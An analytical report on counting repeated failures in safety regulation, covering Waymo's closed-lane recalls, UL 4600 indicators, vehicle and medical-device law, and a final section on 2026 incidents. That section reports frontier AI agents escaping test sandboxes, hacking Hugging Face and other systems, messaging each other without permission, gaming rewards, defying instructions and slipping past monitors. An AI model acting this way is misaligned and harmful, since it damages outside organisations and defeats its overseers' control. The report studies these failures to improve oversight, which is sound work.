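Waymo regards the recalls and pauses as signs that its safety process works. After the November filings, a spokesperson called them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach", Wilkins reports. In June the company stressed that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving and told state and federal regulators, according to Quartz (2026). It also cites its low overall rate of serious crashes, but that rate does not measure how safely its cars handle closed lanes.

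The defence of Waymo is strongest for its response in May. Waymo noticed seven entries into closed lanes, stopped freeway driving within a day and kept its cars off freeways for five weeks, without waiting for an injury or an order. Cruise had paused its driverless service only after losing its California permits. Critics who treat every recall as proof of failure give operators a reason to avoid filing recalls.

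TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* takes the harsher view that the service was never ready for freeways, because they have roadworks every day. Roadworks are indeed so common that a freeway service has to handle them from the start. But the 13 known entries do not show how often the cars failed at roadworks, since the cars may have handled most closures without trouble.

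Waymo's response in the autumn is harder to defend. Its cars entered closed lanes eight times over more than five weeks, after a recall for nearly the same behaviour, and Waymo issued an update but kept its freeway service running. It stopped that service outside California only after the DMV had acted. The May response shows that Waymo can detect entries and stop service quickly, but a safety process also has to establish that a fix works before the cars return, and stop them again if it doesn't. Whether Waymo failed at that last step depends on when it learned of each entry. Its monitoring was slow if its engineers found most of the entries only in early November, but if they knew in October, Waymo chose to keep the service running.

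## Rules that count failures: safety standards, automated-vehicle law and medical-device reporting

California's DMV had no fixed number of closed-lane entries at which it had to act, so it decided for itself in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had made too many. A rule written in advance can settle the limit before an operator and a regulator have a particular case to argue about. It has to specify which events to count, how many are too many, who looks at them and what happens at the limit. Four existing rules differ widely on these points:

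| Rule | Events counted | Threshold | Who looks | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles | Breaches of safety performance indicators | The developer's own, for each claim | The developer | Analysis, then a change to the safety case, the operation or the system |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Traffic infractions and other incidents | None: one infraction permits a sanction | A government regulator | Nothing automatic, but the regulator can restrict or withdraw the authorisation |
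| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Critical and significant occurrences | The type of event, not the number | The authority that approved the vehicle | A report to that authority |
| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 88 | Non-serious incidents and expected side effects | A statistically significant increase | The manufacturer, then national authorities | A trend report, after which an authority can require measures |

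### Safety performance indicators under UL 4600

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Developers who follow UL 4600, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (third and latest edition, 2023), have to use SPIs.

Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain why a measurement needs a threshold. A camera that misses 1 per cent of objects may be acceptable in a car whose other sensors detect them, but dangerous in a car that relies on the camera alone. The threshold specifies how good the measurement must be, and the safety claim is false if the measurement falls short.

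A breach therefore counts against the argument even when nobody is hurt. If the claim is that the car stays stopped while a school bus is loading, a car that drives past disproves it, whether or not a child was in the road. Koopman compares Waymo's defence to a driver contesting a ticket by saying he has done the same thing dozens of times without hitting a child.

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, applies the same reasoning to testing. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who happens not to step into its path, testers should record a near miss. This reveals faults sooner, because fewer conditions have to coincide before a fault shows up.

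Crashes and traffic violations are lagging indicators, which measure harm or danger that has already occurred. Leading indicators, such as the rate at which a sensor misses objects, are supposed to warn of it beforehand. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), UL 4600 does not allow a developer to rely on lagging indicators alone. For a car stopped for a school bus, a leading indicator could be the number of times the software plans to move off while the bus's stop arm is out, even if the car does not move.

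Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, work through an indicator for software that detects traffic cones at highway roadworks. The claim is that the software detects cones well enough. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.66 per cent. During simulated drives, a monitor then checks each video frame and counts it as a failure if the software missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. It groups the frames in tens and calculates

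belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2),

where r is the number of frames that passed and s the number that failed. Ten good frames give a belief of 0.83, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.17. If three of the ten fail, belief falls to 0.58 and disbelief rises to 0.25.

The next step is to update the claim. Herd and Heinemann's method combines the new evidence with the old, then moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of failure, so confidence drops at once and recovers slowly. If engineers simply added seven passes and three failures to the test record, the success rate would fall only from 95.66 to 95.55 per cent, and the long good record would hide the bad frames.

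This is a sensible design for an alarm, because several bad frames in a row may mean that a car is about to drive into roadworks. But the penalty is a design choice, so the resulting confidence shouldn't be treated as a probability when calculating expected harm. The monitor also needs the true number of cones, which is available in a simulator but not on the road, where a car cannot count the cones it has missed. An operator would have to find those another way, for example by having people review a sample of the video.

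Some breaches are visible only across a whole fleet. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the budget allows or part of a trend, and the distance driven helps to tell which. At the budgeted rate, the chance of an incident in the first 5 million kilometres is only 5 per cent, so one that early suggests that the true rate is higher. Over 100 million kilometres, the chance of three or more incidents is 8 per cent, and the chance of four or more is 2 per cent. An operator should decide beforehand how many incidents it will accept over a given distance. Otherwise, it can describe any incident as the one it had budgeted for.

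After a breach, the company looks for the root cause and then changes the safety argument, the system or how it operates. Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions that range from driving more slowly to grounding the fleet, and note that a larger fleet leaves less time to respond. They also describe how the indicators can fail. For example, an indicator can stay within its threshold while the claim is false, or the company may find the cause too late. They therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves, with an alarm for any loss that no lower-level indicator warned of beforehand.

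UL 4600 has two useful provisions for recurring failures. Developers must link each indicator's data to the system version that produced it, which is necessary for judging whether a fix worked. Indicators can also measure the quality of a company's processes, so an operator could claim that at most one in ten of its fixes will fail within six months, and count the failures. Waymo's repeated attempts to keep its cars out of closed lanes would then have counted against its claim that it can fix faults, as well as its claim about freeways.

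The main weakness is that the developer chooses the thresholds and decides how to respond. A regulator might never learn of a breach unless the law requires the developer to report it.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government act after a single failure but doesn't require it to act, however many failures occur. A company designated as the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody in the vehicle is expected to take over, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey. After authorisation, both must keep meeting their conditions, which can include supplying safety data. The government must publish a report each year on how the vehicles are performing.

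The UK government's *Call for Evidence Developing AV Regulatory Framework* explains how the government expects to enforce the Act. A self-driving vehicle commits a traffic infraction if it does anything that would be an offence, or incur a penalty charge, with a human driver in control. Examples include running a red light, stopping on a pedestrian crossing and carrying a child without a seat belt. The regulator will also look into collisions and other harm, such as a passenger falling inside a bus. It can obtain information from the companies, the police and highway authorities, and may use camera footage and complaints from the public.

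The regulator can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement after a single infraction. It can also vary or suspend an authorisation temporarily while it investigates. In most cases, though, the government plans to start with advice and warnings, and to impose formal sanctions if those fail. In choosing a sanction, it will consider how severe the incident was, what caused it, whether the company has broken the rules before, and "whether the same incident has occurred before".

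The call for evidence does not define "the same incident", so a company could treat each incident with a new cause as a first offence unless the regulator groups incidents by hazard.

Compliance notices raise a similar difficulty. A notice can require a company to take specific actions to prevent its vehicles from committing a similar infraction again. If the company takes all of them and the infraction recurs, it can argue that it complied. The regulator could prevent this argument by also specifying a required result in the notice, such as a maximum rate of infractions per encounter.

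The government has decided against a numerical target for safety overall. In a consultation on draft safety principles, the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), it proposes that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It gives several reasons for not turning this into a percentage reduction in collisions:

- Early fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results.
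- Collision rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable.
- Collision figures become available only after the government has had to decide on authorisation.

These are good reasons not to require a fixed reduction in collisions before authorisation, but weaker reasons not to limit repeats of one type of infraction afterwards. Infractions are more common than collisions, so a regulator can detect a pattern sooner. It can also compare the number of infractions with the number of opportunities to commit them.

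The draft principles also include avoiding a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a company could not easily justify a disproportionate risk to schoolchildren by pointing to fewer crashes elsewhere.

Most of this system is not yet in operation. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, and CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. The first parts to take effect provide the legal basis for automated taxi and bus services, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. The call for evidence on enforcement closed on 5 March 2026, and the government appears not to have published its response, so it is unclear how the regulator would treat the fifth repeat of an infraction.

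### UN and EU rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and monitor their vehicles in service. They also need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system (UN News, 2026).

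At a UN session in March, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules rely more on these requirements than on tests with a fixed pass mark (session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations). This approach suits systems that change often and meet situations no test designer has thought of. But an authority then depends more on what happens after approval to find out whether it accepted a bad argument.

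Manufacturers have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The UK government described a draft with three kinds of report: initial notifications, short-term reports and periodic reports. Quick notifications help an authority respond to a single dangerous event, but it would naturally look for recurring ones in the periodic reports. To find a pattern, it would need the events grouped by hazard, with the exposure for each group. Otherwise it would face the same problem San Francisco had with Cruise's incidents.

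The UN drew up a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a Global Technical Regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which countries such as the United States would have to turn into their own rules. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the regulation takes effect in late July 2026, but the UK government expected early 2027. The later date is more plausible for the UN Regulation, since countries normally have six months to object to a new one.

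The European Union already had its own rules for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and these include reporting by manufacturers once the vehicles are in service. The regulation is in force and has changed since 2022. The current consolidated version is dated 24 March 2026.

### Trend reports for medical devices

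Article 88 of the EU Medical Device Regulation comes closest to a legal duty to report a pattern. Manufacturers must report each serious incident individually, generally within 15 days. Since May 2021 they have also had to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side effects. This duty applies if the increase could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks and lead to unacceptable risks to patients or others.

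The manufacturer sets the baseline, which is the foreseeable frequency or severity of such incidents over a given period. It must also describe in its surveillance plan how it will decide whether an increase is significant, and over what period. National authorities can assess a trend report and require the manufacturer to act, but filing a report does not automatically take the device off the market.

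A hypothetical AI device examines CT scans of the head and moves those with suspected bleeding to the front of the radiologist's queue. A missed bleed could cause serious harm, so the manufacturer has to assess it as a possible serious incident. Sometimes, though, the software fails to process a scan, which then stays in the ordinary queue. Even if the resulting delays have been short and harmless, these failures matter in large numbers, because a device that often fails to sort scans provides little benefit.

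From its validation tests and the first months of use, the manufacturer expects 2 failures per 1,000 scans. Hospitals run 5,000 scans a month through the device, so the baseline is 10 failures a month. The manufacturer then has to choose the monthly number at which it will treat the increase as significant. Under the Poisson model, two possible limits compare as follows:

| Failures in a month that trigger a report | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of detecting a doubled rate in the first month |
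|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 84% |
| 20 | 4% | 53% |

A device at its baseline rate reaches a limit of 16 in about 5 per cent of months, which matches the usual 5 per cent test. Because the manufacturer repeats the test every month, it would have nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm each year. A limit of 20 avoids most false alarms and would still detect a doubled rate within two months about 78 per cent of the time. The higher limit is probably better for harmless delays, but the manufacturer should accept more false alarms for a more dangerous failure.

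The total can also hide a problem at one hospital. Suppose ten hospitals each run 500 scans a month, so each expects one failure a month. One of them installs a new scanner that the software handles badly, and its failure rate rises fivefold. The total has only about an 8 per cent chance of reaching 20 in a month. A separate limit of five for that hospital would have a 56 per cent chance of detecting the problem each month. But separate limits for all ten hospitals would give a 36 per cent chance of at least one false alarm a year, so the manufacturer would need a quick way to check each alarm before reporting a trend.

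A manufacturer can also hide a slow deterioration by updating its baseline. If the failure rate rises by 20 per cent a year and the manufacturer resets the baseline every January, each year's increase may seem normal, although the rate doubles in four years. The manufacturer should therefore also compare the current rate with the original baseline. The same applies to a robotaxi operator that compares each software release only with the previous one.

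### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*), Lee and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised up to November 2024 with the agency's recall records. They found that 60 devices, about 6 per cent, had a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these.

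About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. This suggests that regulators should watch devices most closely when they are new, which is also when manufacturers have the least data for a baseline. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because many of the devices were too recent to have had a late recall.

The recalled devices averaged three recalls each, but that average doesn't measure how often fixes failed. A device's recalls may involve different faults, and the agency can record several recalls for a single problem that affects several products. To count recurrences, researchers would have to group the recalls by hazard and check which ones came after a remedy for the same hazard.

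Lee and colleagues also found that many recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, and that publicly traded companies made about 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. Pressure from investors to launch early could explain these companies' high share of recalls. Large companies also sell to more hospitals, which gives their devices more chances to fail, and they may be better at finding and reporting faults. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many scans or tests each device performed.

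### Penalty points for a fleet

None of these rules forces an operator to stop after a set number of repeated failures. Koopman suggests that US states consider such a rule, modelled on penalty points for human drivers. Repeated dangerous driving would force a stand-down or exclude a situation from the operational design domain. In early 2026, before California restricted Waymo's freeway driving, he argued that a person who had broken the school bus rules dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, while Waymo had faced no visible consequence from state regulators.

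Koopman does not specify the number of points, and applying a human driver's limit to a whole fleet does not work. British drivers normally lose their licence if they reach 12 points within three years, and running a red light adds at least three. If passing a loading school bus also added three points, and a fleet counted as one driver, Waymo's Austin fleet would have lost its licence after four violations. At the rate of violations in autumn 2025, that would have taken less than three weeks, and the fleet would have had 72 points by mid-January.

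The objection is that a fleet drives far more than a person. A person who drives 250 miles a week covers 39,000 miles in three years. At the earlier estimates of 200 cars and 1,000 miles per car per week, the Austin fleet covered that distance every 33 hours. Even a fleet of excellent drivers would soon reach 12 points, and a larger fleet would reach them sooner even if it were no more dangerous per mile.

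Simply scaling the limit by mileage would make it too lenient. The Austin fleet drove about 4.2 million miles in the 21 weeks to mid-January, 108 times as far as the person does in three years. Multiplying the limit by 108 would have allowed the fleet about 430 school bus violations before it lost its licence. At the rate per mile for all cars in Austin, it would have committed about nine. The limit for human drivers is so generous per mile because police catch only a small share of violations, and because it is meant to remove the worst drivers, not to define safe driving.

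The limit for a fleet should therefore come from the safety case and be based on the number of loading buses its cars meet, not the miles they drive. Suppose the operator claims at most one violation per 10,000 loading buses, and its cars meet 30,000 in a school term. The limit could be seven violations, the number that contradicted the same claim in the earlier example. A fleet that just met the claim would have about a 3 per cent chance of reaching that limit, and a fleet with three times the claimed violation rate would have a 79 per cent chance.

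A points system could also take account of failed fixes. Suppose an operator installs a fix and claims that it has cut the rate to one violation per 100,000 loading buses. If the claim is true, the chance of a violation within the first 5,000 encounters is only 5 per cent. A regulator could therefore exclude loading buses from the operational design domain after one violation in that period, instead of waiting for seven. An operator that claimed a smaller improvement would face a less strict test, so the rule would discourage companies from announcing that a problem is solved before they know it is.

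Human drivers' points expire after a few years, but a fleet's should expire only after its cars have faced the same situation enough times. Otherwise, a company could clear its record by waiting through a summer holiday, when its cars meet no school buses. Points might expire after 30,000 school-bus encounters without a violation, the number needed to support the original claim with 95 per cent confidence.

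The points also have to apply to the operator and the hazard rather than to individual cars, because all the cars run similar software and taking one off the road would achieve nothing. They have to reflect severity too, because a regulator would learn little about danger from a total that treated a car stopped on a pedestrian crossing the same as one that passes a loading school bus.

A reader who commented on Koopman's article objected that almost everyone commits ten or more moving violations a day, and that rare failures may be worth accepting if automated vehicles save lives overall. The first point is a good reason not to compare a company's complete logs with the few violations people are ticketed for. Both counts should come from the same source, such as Austin's bus cameras. The second point is the argument from average safety again, which is a much weaker objection to keeping the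 vehicles out of one situation than to grounding a fleet.

### Limits that discourage reporting

A limit on the number of failures also gives an operator a reason to find fewer of them. Suppose two fleets each pass 20 loading buses illegally. One operator checks its logs thoroughly and reports 18 violations. The other could report only 6 without lying, by reviewing less video or defining a violation more narrowly. A limit of 10 would then restrict only the more careful operator.

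Regulators can partly correct for this if they have an independent source of data. Suppose cameras on a sample of school buses record 20 violations, and the operator had already found 15 of them. The operator finds about three quarters of its violations, so the regulator can estimate the true total by dividing the operator's reported number by 0.75. In the two-fleet example, correcting each count this way would give 20 violations for both fleets, and the careful operator would no longer be at a disadvantage. This works only if the operator monitors its cars equally well where there are no cameras, and if the violations that cameras record are no easier for it to find than others.

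The British Act also penalises concealment. A company commits an offence if it gives false information about the safety of its vehicles or withholds information it was required to provide. The offence is more serious if the information would have revealed a heightened risk of a specific kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. The UK government notes that the company could face an unlimited fine and that senior managers could go to prison. This gives companies a strong reason to report a pattern of near misses. But a company that never looked for the pattern has nothing to withhold, so the law also has to require companies to monitor their vehicles.

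Another approach is to protect people who report failures. US pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Britain plans a "learning culture" in which companies and the regulator share findings from investigations. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame.

This protection cannot include letting a fleet operate as before. Unlike a pilot's mistake, which may be over by the time the pilot reports it, a software fault remains in every car until the operator removes it. A regulator could therefore promise not to fine an operator for violations that it reports promptly, but still restrict its cars. The operator would lose some revenue by reporting, but much less if the restriction applied only around school buses that are loading than if it covered the whole service.

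## Frontier AI models: agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its logs for unreported failures. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. It began the search because its competitor OpenAI had just disclosed a larger break-in by OpenAI's models.

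The models in these incidents were frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They were working as agents, which means they pursued a task through a long series of actions on a computer. Companies test agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should keep those actions from affecting anything outside. When companies test how well a model can hack, they remove some of the safeguards planned for the released version, because these would hide what the model can do. The safety case for such a test therefore depends heavily on the claim that the agent cannot reach real systems.

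### The events of 2026

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI dates the first signs to May, when it was training new research models. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages, and on 26 May one reached the internet. On 4 July their activity caused an outage of an internal service. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. By 8 July, when OpenAI says the rebuild was complete, agents had regained internet access and were exchanging messages again.

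Over the next few days, agents stuck on difficult tasks looked for the answers elsewhere. They broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company linked the activity to an intrusion that Hugging Face had already disclosed.

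Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers three incidents in six test runs. A fourth incident, from January, was not found until August because the first search had missed some records. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, the company's testing partner, had left access open.

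Other events became public over the same summer:

| Event | Known harm | Made public by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents on a German programming wiki, from May | About 17,000 posts on someone else's site | Outside researchers, 4 September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face and a Modal customer, July | Credentials and limited private data taken | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Claude models in four incidents, from January | Data taken, records deleted, malicious code run on 15 systems | Anthropic, 30 July and September |
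| Claude Mythos 5 in a British government test | Unauthorised actions on the internet | UK AI Security Institute, 4 August |
| OpenAI models in tests by two outside partners | Activity beyond the limits of the tests | OpenAI, 4 August |

OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July. It quarantined the research model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, though some other research was resuming. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as a safety case should. By contrast, OpenAI had restarted its tests in early July without understanding what the agents had been doing.

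Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. By 31 August, when it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had resumed the tests with software that blocks attempts to leave the sandbox and ends the run. Anthropic had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some still needed review. It now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every test. In these accounts, neither company said it was withdrawing a released model.

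### Separate incidents or one pattern

OpenAI first handled the problem as a single security incident. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the agents had built a message board. The events of 8 July had a new cause, because the agents used different weaknesses, but the same hazard had recurred within three days of the response. The security team had blocked one route out of the test environment, but the agents still tended to look for others.

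In the later investigation, OpenAI identified four patterns: cheating to get a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training may have reinforced some of these behaviors, because agents sometimes earned rewards after using unintended methods.

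But OpenAI did not disclose every incident in the pattern. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) recounts how researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the posts on the German wiki. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the episode public and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. After the Hugging Face incident, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said it had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes another OpenAI case, in which an internal model spent about an hour getting around its sandbox to post results publicly, against an explicit instruction.

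In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they reached was part of the exercise. In September, it assessed all four incidents together, though the fourth in less depth, and concluded instead that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been willing to risk harm to finish a task. Its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original run, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

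In the January incident, according to SecurityWeek, the model found the same route to the internet as in one of the incidents disclosed in July. That later incident therefore repeated a failure that nobody had recorded. If someone had reviewed the January run at the time, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed that route months earlier.

Both companies changed their engineering faster than their published safety arguments. Anthropic had been publishing risk reports since October 2025. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe on their own initiative. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, broadly agreed and recommended that Anthropic track incidents. After the summer of 2026, Anthropic added tests for the behaviours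 it had found and promised to say more about security in its next risk report. It said the incidents had changed its view of how much harm these known weaknesses could do, but gave no revised estimate of the overall risk.

OpenAI announced a stronger incident response plan. In a statement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, it also said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", its published policy on severe risks. OpenAI's August account did not include a revised framework.

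### The European Commission and the research exemption

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose AI, order corrections and impose fines (Tech Policy Press). The Commission sent its first questions to more than 30 companies that month (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It emerged in October that the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

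Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Bloomberg mentions a maximum fine of 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In reply, an unnamed official said the Commission would not police testing as such, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Both views appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

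Scannell's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the exemption, though the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. An escaped agent is acting in the real world, but nobody intended to test it there, so this exclusion may not help the Commission much. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires companies to assess systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. Even if the exemption covers the test, it does not necessarily excuse a company from reconsidering the safety of a similar model that it already sells.

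### When an incident must change the assessment

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must assess and reduce those risks. They must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. But the Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent reaching the internet without doing harm would not count as one.

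The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by both companies, goes further. Signatories write a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think the justification has been seriously undermined. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving the same model or a similar one. Signatories must send a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

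California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the summer's events probably fell outside both categories. The law also does not automatically require a company to revise its framework after an incident.

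None of the three sets a stricter consequence for a second event than for a first. The code comes closest, because it requires incident reports to mention related patterns, including data on near misses. Under the code, OpenAI's observations of late May could have been grounds for revising a safety argument before anything was stolen, but only if the people who saw them had recognised a near miss and told whoever maintained the argument.

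### Dynamic safety cases

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a way to make that connection. Cârlan had also co-written the safety case template for autonomous vehicles described at the start. The proposal applies UL 4600's safety performance indicators to frontier models. Developers write the safety argument in a form that software can check. When an indicator crosses its threshold, the system identifies the affected claims and whatever depends on them. People then decide how to revise the argument and whether the model may stay in use. The paper's example is a safety case about hacking ability.

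For OpenAI's tests, one claim would be that agents cannot reach the internet. Its indicator could be the number of unauthorised connections, with a threshold of zero. The connection on 26 May would have disproved the claim, along with the argument that containment made it safe to test models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI would then have had to stop or justify such tests more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face.

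This only works for indicators that someone has thought of and can measure. Anthropic had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic ran its newer offline monitors on the old records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A different monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, caught such behaviour reliably.

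Companies and regulators have adopted parts of the idea. The code of practice requires developers to state when a justification would fail, and OpenAI's alerts can lead to a pause within half an hour. However, neither company's published account describes an alert automatically marking a claim in a safety case as doubtful. Without that step, staff can stop a dangerous run, correct the fault and restart the run without changing the argument that permitted it.

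### Why a failure rate is hard to establish

The first difficulty is deciding what to count. Anthropic's four incidents took place in seven test runs. The OECD's incident monitor has separate entries for *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) and *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), although both describe the same episode. The AI Incident Database lists the wiki posts as a separate incident. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of what seemed to be OpenAI's agents on other websites, so the total was still rising.

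An escape can also be part of the test. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic told a model to try to leave its sandbox. The model succeeded, then published details of what it had done. Only what it did after the escape should count as a failure, because Anthropic had told it to try to get out. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, distinguishes between events by scoring how far an agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to conceal.

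Exposure is even less certain. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. That rate is about 2,500 times lower, although the models had not become any safer. The useful denominator would be the number of hacking tests that had internet access by mistake, but Anthropic has not published it. In its August account, OpenAI gives the number of tasks in its test, 898, but not the number of runs.

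Models also change too quickly for a long record to accumulate. Under the Poisson model, showing that the incident rate had fallen tenfold from one in 47,000 runs would take about 1.4 million runs without an incident, ten times as many as Anthropic first reviewed. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, and a record from one model is only partial evidence about the next, as with a robotaxi after a software update.

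Anthropic therefore compared models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30 per cent. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one severe action across three such misconfigured tests would be about 66 per cent. Anthropic warns that the result may not carry over to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated.

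The failures of OpenAI's agents also violated the assumption that failures are independent. An agent that found a way out could tell the others, so the first escape made further escapes likely. Treating each run as having the same small risk would have greatly understated the chance of a large incident.

A company can measure the rate of escapes accurately and still underestimate the danger. Suppose one escape in 1,000 does 10,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one. Those rare escapes would account for about nine tenths of the expected harm, yet a company that had seen 20 escapes would have a 98 per cent chance of having seen none of them. An assessor therefore has to judge the possible harm from what the agent could have reached and done in each escape, just as the possible harm from a harmless school bus violation has to be judged from its details.

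### Continue or pause

Both companies argue that a model's dangerous abilities must be tested before release. OpenAI (2026) argued this on 4 August, when it disclosed the incidents at its outside testing partners. Both also point out that released models have protections these tests lacked. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT instructions and controls could make a model over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. It also stresses that its models worked alone, kept to their assigned exercises and did not hide what they did.

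OpenAI paused some training, and it expects other developers, including those of open-source models, to reach similar capabilities soon. Anthropic wants governments and the industry to agree on a verifiable way to control the pace of development. A company that paused alone might only fall behind less careful competitors, which is a reasonable argument for coordination but does not make the company's own tests any safer.

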